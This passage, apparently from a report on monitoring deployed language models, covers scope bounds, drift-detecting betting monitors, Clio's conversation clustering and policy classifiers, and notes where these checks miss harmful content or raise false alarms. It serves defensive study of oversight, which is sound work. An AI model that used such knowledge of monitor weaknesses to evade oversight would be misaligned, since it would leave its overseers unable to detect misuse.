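Suppose k is 2, the forbidden answer has 20 tokens, VALID makes up to 4 attempts, and the guide gives each token a probability of 2^−6, or about 1.6 percent. Then G(y) is 2^−120 and the bound is

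2^40 × 2^2 × 2^−120 = 2^−78

This bound is about 3 in a trillion trillion, but it applies only to this exact sequence of 20 tokens, and the same forbidden advice can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If there were 15 suitable choices for each of the 20 tokens, there would be 15^20 such texts, which is slightly more than 2^78. If each had a bound of 2^−78, the bounds would add up to more than 1, so the sum wouldn't limit the chance that VALID returns at least one of them. That chance could still be tiny, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

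Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds for all forbidden texts, or even describe the whole set precisely. They instead take a finite sample of forbidden texts and report the highest bound for any one of them. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could aim for a bound of about one in a billion if it can tolerate one forbidden answer from the sample per year. That calculation is right for a single text, but with 10,000 texts in the sample, the guaranteed limit on returning any of them would be 10,000 times higher.

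They tested VALID on medical questions. The general model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide was a much smaller model trained on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. The forbidden texts were questions and answers on other subjects, such as geography. At the limit k that separated the two groups best, VALID rejected 99 percent of the forbidden texts and only 1 percent of the medical ones. Stricter guarantees cost more correct answers:

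| Highest bound for a sampled forbidden text | Correct and accepted answers |
|---|---|
| no guarantee | 73.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 66.7% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 47.7% |

The guide does not see the request, which also has a drawback. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax assistant that may correctly answer "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due. The same answer would pass if someone asked how often to shower. Training the general model to repeat the subject in its answers would help, because the word "shower" would make the answer less probable under the guide.

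An organisation also needs the probability that the general model assigns to each complete answer, and enough in-scope text to train the guide. The benefits office could use its old letters, but these contain personal information, and a guide trained on them would mostly reflect the rules of past years.

### In scope but unreliable

A check on scope determines whether the assistant should handle a request. It doesn't determine whether the answer will be right. At the benefits office, all four combinations can occur:

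| | Likely to get a good answer | Likely to get a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Where do I find the application form?" | "I earn wages in three currencies. What do I enter as income?" |
| Off-scope | "Write a program that sorts a list of names." | "What will this year's tax bill be for my shop?" |

A perfect topic classifier would let the question about currencies through because it is clearly about the application form, but the answer depends on a local exchange-rate rule that the model may never have encountered. The office would refuse the programming question, even though the model would almost certainly answer it well, because the office isn't paying for programming help.

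Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained to summarise BBC articles was given CNN articles and often produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. These articles are in scope for a service that summarises news, so a topic classifier would accept them, but a detector such as AP-OOD could flag them as unfamiliar. The service should then send the article to a person rather than tell the user that it is out of scope. An organisation that uses both checks should therefore keep their alarms separate.

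When the office replaces version 12 of its rules with version 13, some of the assistant's answers may become wrong even if applicants keep asking the same questions in the same words. No scope check can detect this concept shift, so the office has to compare the assistant's answers with the current rules.

The office could keep a set of real questions with answers that caseworkers have approved, sort them by subject, and rerun them whenever the rules, the instructions or the rented model change. Caseworkers could also check a random sample of conversations every month, including refusals, since an applicant who wrongly gets no answer may give up. If the assistant often answered questions about self-employment incorrectly, the office could remove that subject from the stated scope and send those questions to a caseworker until its answers improved.

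## Monitoring a general-purpose model that has no stated scope

The benefits office's assistant has a scope because the office wrote one. Suppose a caseworker also has a personal account with a general chatbot, pastes in a housing-support application, and asks whether it contains an error that would change the payment. The answer looks sensible, and within a month twenty colleagues are each pasting in ten applications a day.

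The chatbot may apply another city's income limit, and applicants' personal details are leaving the office. Some of the pasted files may also be among the 100 that caseworkers are supposed to check in full each month. If so, the office would record the chatbot's guesses as true outcomes and use them to evaluate its own model.

The director of the office could say at once that nobody approved this use. The company that runs the chatbot has no such statement to check the conversations against. It could use one of four substitutes:

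| Reference | A conversation is "outside" if | Who has the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | the model learned from nothing similar | the company |
| Evaluation prompts | nobody tested the model on similar requests | the company, and the public for published tests |
| Last month's conversations | users were not making similar requests | the company |
| Usage policy | the company forbids it | everyone |

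### The training data

The caseworker's file would almost certainly look familiar to the model, because the web is full of benefit forms and advice on filling them in. But familiarity is a poor guide to how well a model answers. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and OpenAI's models. They trained three open models on some users' prompts and measured how badly each model predicted the text of other users' prompts, a quantity called perplexity. Perplexity was close to what they found when they divided the prompts at random. They suspect that the models had already been trained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict. Yet the same models gave worse answers to the new prompts than models trained on matching data did.

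### The evaluation prompts

A company could instead treat a request as inside the intended context if it has tested the model on similar requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for relying on a safety test: it must have enough prompts, the prompts must represent real use, and good results must carry over to prompts outside the test.

The number of prompts is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, and the company wants to know whether its true rate of harmful answers is p or half of p. The evidence from the clean result is

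P(no harm | rate p) / P(no harm | rate p/2) = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^520

If p is 1 in 100, this ratio is about 0.07. A company that initially thought both rates equally likely should then give the higher one about a 7 percent chance. If p is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44 percent. At that rate, cutting the odds tenfold would take about 4,600 prompts. A clean test is therefore good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones.

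A harm rate measured on prompts unlike real requests may be a poor guide to harm in ordinary conversations, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. Kaur compares this to medicine, where a substitute measure supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts health in the population that will get the treatment.

Some tests of general ability use real conversations. *Prosa* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, does this, and it describes another test that took 500 prompts from the logs of a public site for comparing models. But users differ from site to site. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared public collections with conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. WildChat, one of those collections, had many requests for image-generation prompts, while another had more conversations in which people tested a model's limits.

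Other tests use language models to imitate users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) gives 24 simulators the goals of real WildChat users and measures how far the simulated conversations differ from the real ones. It also compares real users who had similar goals with each other, because people write differently even when they want similar things. A company could make the same comparisons with its test prompts, and worry only if they differ from real conversations by more than real conversations differ from each other.

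None of this would help much with the caseworker. A test might include questions about welfare law, but it probably wouldn't include a complete application from this city, and whoever wrote it would need version 12 of the rules to know the right answer.

### Last month's conversations

Recent use is the closest equivalent to the reference data of an ordinary risk model. To test how stable use is, Seegmiller and Preum split the English prompts in WildChat, which date from April 2023 to May 2024, by month, user type and region. They measured the similarity between groups with MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 where lower values mean a larger difference.

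For each comparison they also trained two copies of a model. One learned from the older or different group, and the other from data that included the group in the test. GPT-4o then judged whose answers were better:

| Comparison | Similarity | Matched copy won | Other copy won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
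| Different types of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's summary figure, a "73% average loss", is the average share of comparisons the unmatched copy lost, not a drop in the quality of its answers. The effect over time was modest, since the copy with older data still won 37 percent of comparisons.

The similarity score also predicted harm poorly. Types of user differed from each other slightly less than months did, yet the matched copy's advantage was far larger for types of user, possibly because heavy users reuse templates. A model that has learned a user's templates has an advantage on the next prompt that uses them, even if no prompt appears in both the training and the test data. Language may explain part of the regional gap, because the paper's example of a prompt from Paris is in French, although the study was meant to cover only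 English. The three models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest chatbots.

Using last month's conversations as the reference has two further problems. First, anything that has become common counts as normal, so if the caseworkers start in January, their requests are part of the baseline for February. Second, one office produces very little of the traffic. If the service handles a million conversations a day, the office's 200 are 0.02 percent of them. Seegmiller and Preum compared samples of 1,000 prompts, and about four out of five samples of that size would contain none from the office.

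### How Clio groups conversations

To compare one month with another, a company first needs to know what people are doing, preferably without having its staff read their conversations. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. A language model notes facts about each conversation, such as what the user wants. Ordinary software counts others, such as the number of messages.
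2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and an algorithm called k-means sorts them into groups.
3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language, growth or the share of refusals.

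Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, so accuracy on them may be lower. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

In a million real conversations, Clio found that web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10 percent. It also found groups few people would have listed in advance, such as interpreting dreams and running tabletop role-playing games.

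Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model leaves private details out of its descriptions, Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, the group summaries also omit private details, and a final check removes any group whose summary still contains some. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final groups. The audit does not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries.

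These protections also remove much of the context. Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include details that identify a small organisation, and Clio does not support analysis by location. An analyst might learn that people use Claude to check benefit applications, but not that twenty of them work in the same office. The published results also leave out business customers, so the caseworkers, who use personal accounts, would disappear from the figures if their office bought them a business subscription.

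For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Finding a covariate shift also requires looking at many conversations together. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is unsuited to detecting rare behaviour and can't prove that something isn't happening.

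### A monitor that learns what to look for

With Clio, an analyst has to notice a change. Zhou and colleagues automate this step with the betting method for streams. This is difficult because text can change in so many ways. A monitor that tracks one feature, such as message length, will miss most changes, and one that tracks everything at once will be slow to detect any of them.

Their monitor therefore keeps retraining a classifier to separate recent texts from earlier ones. The classifier's score, f, is the suspected direction of change, and the monitor bets that the next text will score higher than the original texts did.

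For the bet to be fair, the monitor needs to know the average score of the original texts. Nobody knows this exactly, so the monitor estimates it from a calibration set, a sample of texts from before any change:

r = f(new text) − average f in the calibration set

M_now = (M_before + 1) × (1 + 0.5 × r)

M is the bettors' total wealth. Suppose the monitor is running on the office's own assistant and is testing whether more people are asking about child benefit. Let f be 1 for a message that mentions it and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 30 calibration messages mention it, f averages 0.1. Each new message that mentions child benefit multiplies M by 1.45, and any other message multiplies it by 0.95. If one new message in ten mentions child benefit, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If four in ten do, M typically grows by about an eighth with each message.

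The calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. If one in ten messages is about child benefit, nearly one in five calibration sets of 30 messages will contain at most one such message. If the set contains exactly one, the bettor gains about 3 percent per message on average even though nothing has changed, and this will eventually cause a false alarm.

This is why the theorem concerns large calibration sets. It guarantees that, as the set grows, the average run length before a false alarm becomes at least as long as the organisation intended. The calibration texts must come from the original distribution and be independent of the stream, and the monitor's bets must not depend on them. The classifiers also can't be too flexible. The theorem doesn't specify how large the set has to be. The good results with 30 texts are averages over many calibration sets, so an office could still get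 alarms too early with the particular set it uses.

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the direction. One works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. Another asks a language model to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing, and a combined version uses both. They tested these on three datasets:

| Data | Change | Fastest learning monitor |
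|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | mentions of ambiance rise from 52 to 88 percent | language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | yellow bills rise from 17 to 64 percent | combined |
| Doctors' edits to AI-written notes | the supplier updates the note-taking system | combined and embeddings |

On the restaurant reviews, the language model soon proposed the right question, whether a review mentions the atmosphere. A fixed monitor given a written description of the change from the start was slower to detect it, which shows how hard it is to describe a change in a form that a detector can use.

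The medical test is the most realistic. At the University of California, San Francisco, an AI system drafts notes of rheumatology appointments and doctors correct them. The supplier updated the system in February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. Zhou and colleagues built streams from notes written up to 60 days before and after the update. All the learning monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones, and the questions partly showed what had changed. In one stream, the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content fell from 91 to 68 percent.

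Doctors also reported better notes, but the answers to the monitor's questions don't show that the drafts became more accurate overall. Across the questions about clinical corrections, the average share of notes with a "yes" rose from 56 to 61 percent. These averages are hard to interpret because the monitor selects questions whose answers are changing, and some of the questions overlap.

The question-based monitor cost about $14 per stream of medical notes. It also depends on a rented language model to answer the questions, so if the supplier replaces that model without notice, the answers may change even when the notes have not.

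Because a hospital's note-taking system has one job, a sample of its old notes is a sensible reference for detecting drift. A general chatbot's users change what they do every week, so an alarm for any change would be correct but almost useless. The known shifts in the experiments also affected a large part of the stream, while the benefits office contributes only 0.02 percent.

### The usage policy

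Of the four references, only a usage policy states what people should do, not just what they have done. But it mostly lists forbidden uses. Anthropic's, for example, bans political campaigning and sexually explicit content but doesn't mention checking a form for errors. A conversation also often doesn't show whether a rule applies. An applicant who checks the form before submitting it is using the model acceptably, but could enter exactly the same text as the caseworker.

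Companies enforce their policies partly with classifiers, and Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. These often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. Benefit files do too, so a classifier might well flag the caseworker by mistake. But Anthropic's classifiers flagged only 31 percent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of explicit material.

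Any list of harms will have gaps. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, propose modelling acceptable use instead and flagging whatever is different. They collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public sets of instructions. Three models turn each prompt into an embedding, and the detector asks four questions about where a new prompt lies:

- Is it in the neighbourhood of any harmless prompt?
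- In how many such neighbourhoods is it?
- Are there any harmless prompts in its own neighbourhood?
- What share of all the harmless prompts is there?

A prompt's neighbourhood extends to its k-th nearest neighbour. Three models together give twelve numbers per prompt, and a final model learns which combinations of these numbers are typical of harmless prompts. A new prompt's own neighbourhood depends on the other new prompts in its batch, so the same prompt can score differently in different batches.

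The table shows how many harmless prompts each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the harmful texts. It uses the better of the detector's two versions and the best competing method for each collection:

| Harmful texts | *Trust The Typical* | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2% | 52% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 4% | 11% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17% | 14% |
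| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 16% | 67% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45% | 67% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 59% | 36% |
| XSTest (borderline requests) | 81% | 74% |

The paper reports a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval relative to a classifier that flagged 75 percent. Compared with the best competitor in its results, the reduction is still about 26-fold.

It would be wrong to read the low figures as proof that the detector recognises harm.

 

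The harmless prompts in these tests were instructions from the same three sources as the reference, while the offensive texts were mostly posts and comments, so a detector could separate the two by style alone. The weaker results on harmful requests, which are written as instructions, fit this explanation, and Lee and Kang found a similar effect with images. The detector's AUC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as students' questions is some evidence against it, although a single method of disguise may have a recognisable style of its own.

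When Ganguly and colleagues used a collection in which even the "safe" answers contained profanity, every method they tried did little better than chance. They conclude that the approach depends on a carefully chosen reference. The reference can be small, since 500 to 1,000 examples gave most of the gain. The benefits office could therefore supply its own examples of approved requests, but those examples would amount to a stated scope.

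### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects the views of people who do this work. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33 federal employees, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium respectively. Two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by theme.

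Some participants said that monitoring depends on the use case, and that common tools are hard to build because organisations calculate their measures differently for each use. Others were unsure what to measure, or what to do when they found an anomaly.

Another theme was that the people who could act often can't see how a model is being used. The report cites earlier research that found developers don't know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors this and tells them. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, there may be nobody who can monitor its use. Employers have the same problem when staff use personal accounts, which one participant described as "not knowing who's using what systems where". Participants also said that many organisations don't monitor for violations of their terms of service.

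The caseworkers' chatbot combines these problems. The company has the conversations and the office has the rules, but neither has both.

The report is useful for identifying problems but can't show how common they are. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, nobody recorded the discussions, and the quotations come from notes. The attendance figures add up to 216, but the text gives a total of over 250. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it misses all the work from 2026 described here.

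### Must somebody state a context?

One position is that every real use has a context, even if the model has none. The caseworker's use has all six parts: housing-support applicants, this city, version 12 of the rules, the fields on the form, an error that changes the payment, and a decision about whether to correct it. The director could write them down in an afternoon. Without that list, the company can detect that something is unusual or forbidden, but not that the chatbot is using the wrong income limit. This section's strongest result from a real deployment, the monitoring of medical notes, also came from a system with one clear job.

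The opposing position is that general assistants are valuable because nobody has to state a scope for each use. A person can ask about a dream, a broken program and a letter to the landlord in one evening. Most of these uses would not exist if the company had needed a tested scope for each. Clio's thousands of groups suggest that a list written in advance would have left out many uses. Requiring a statement for every use would also push people towards tools without that requirement, much as the caseworkers turned to their personal accounts.

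The second position is convincing when the person who asks also bears the consequences and can judge the answer. Someone who gets a bad recipe can cook something else. The position is much weaker for the benefits office, because the applicants didn't choose the chatbot, may never learn that a caseworker used it, and lose money if it is wrong. The office also uses the chatbot this way 200 times a day, so describing the use once adds little effort per case.

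The office doesn't have to predict every use in advance. It could give staff an approved account, tell them that it inspects the logs, and group the conversations every month as Clio does. At Clio's published rate, grouping 4,000 conversations would cost about $2. If one group was about checking applications, the director could forbid that use, or write down its intended context and have caseworkers test the chatbot on applications they had already checked in full.
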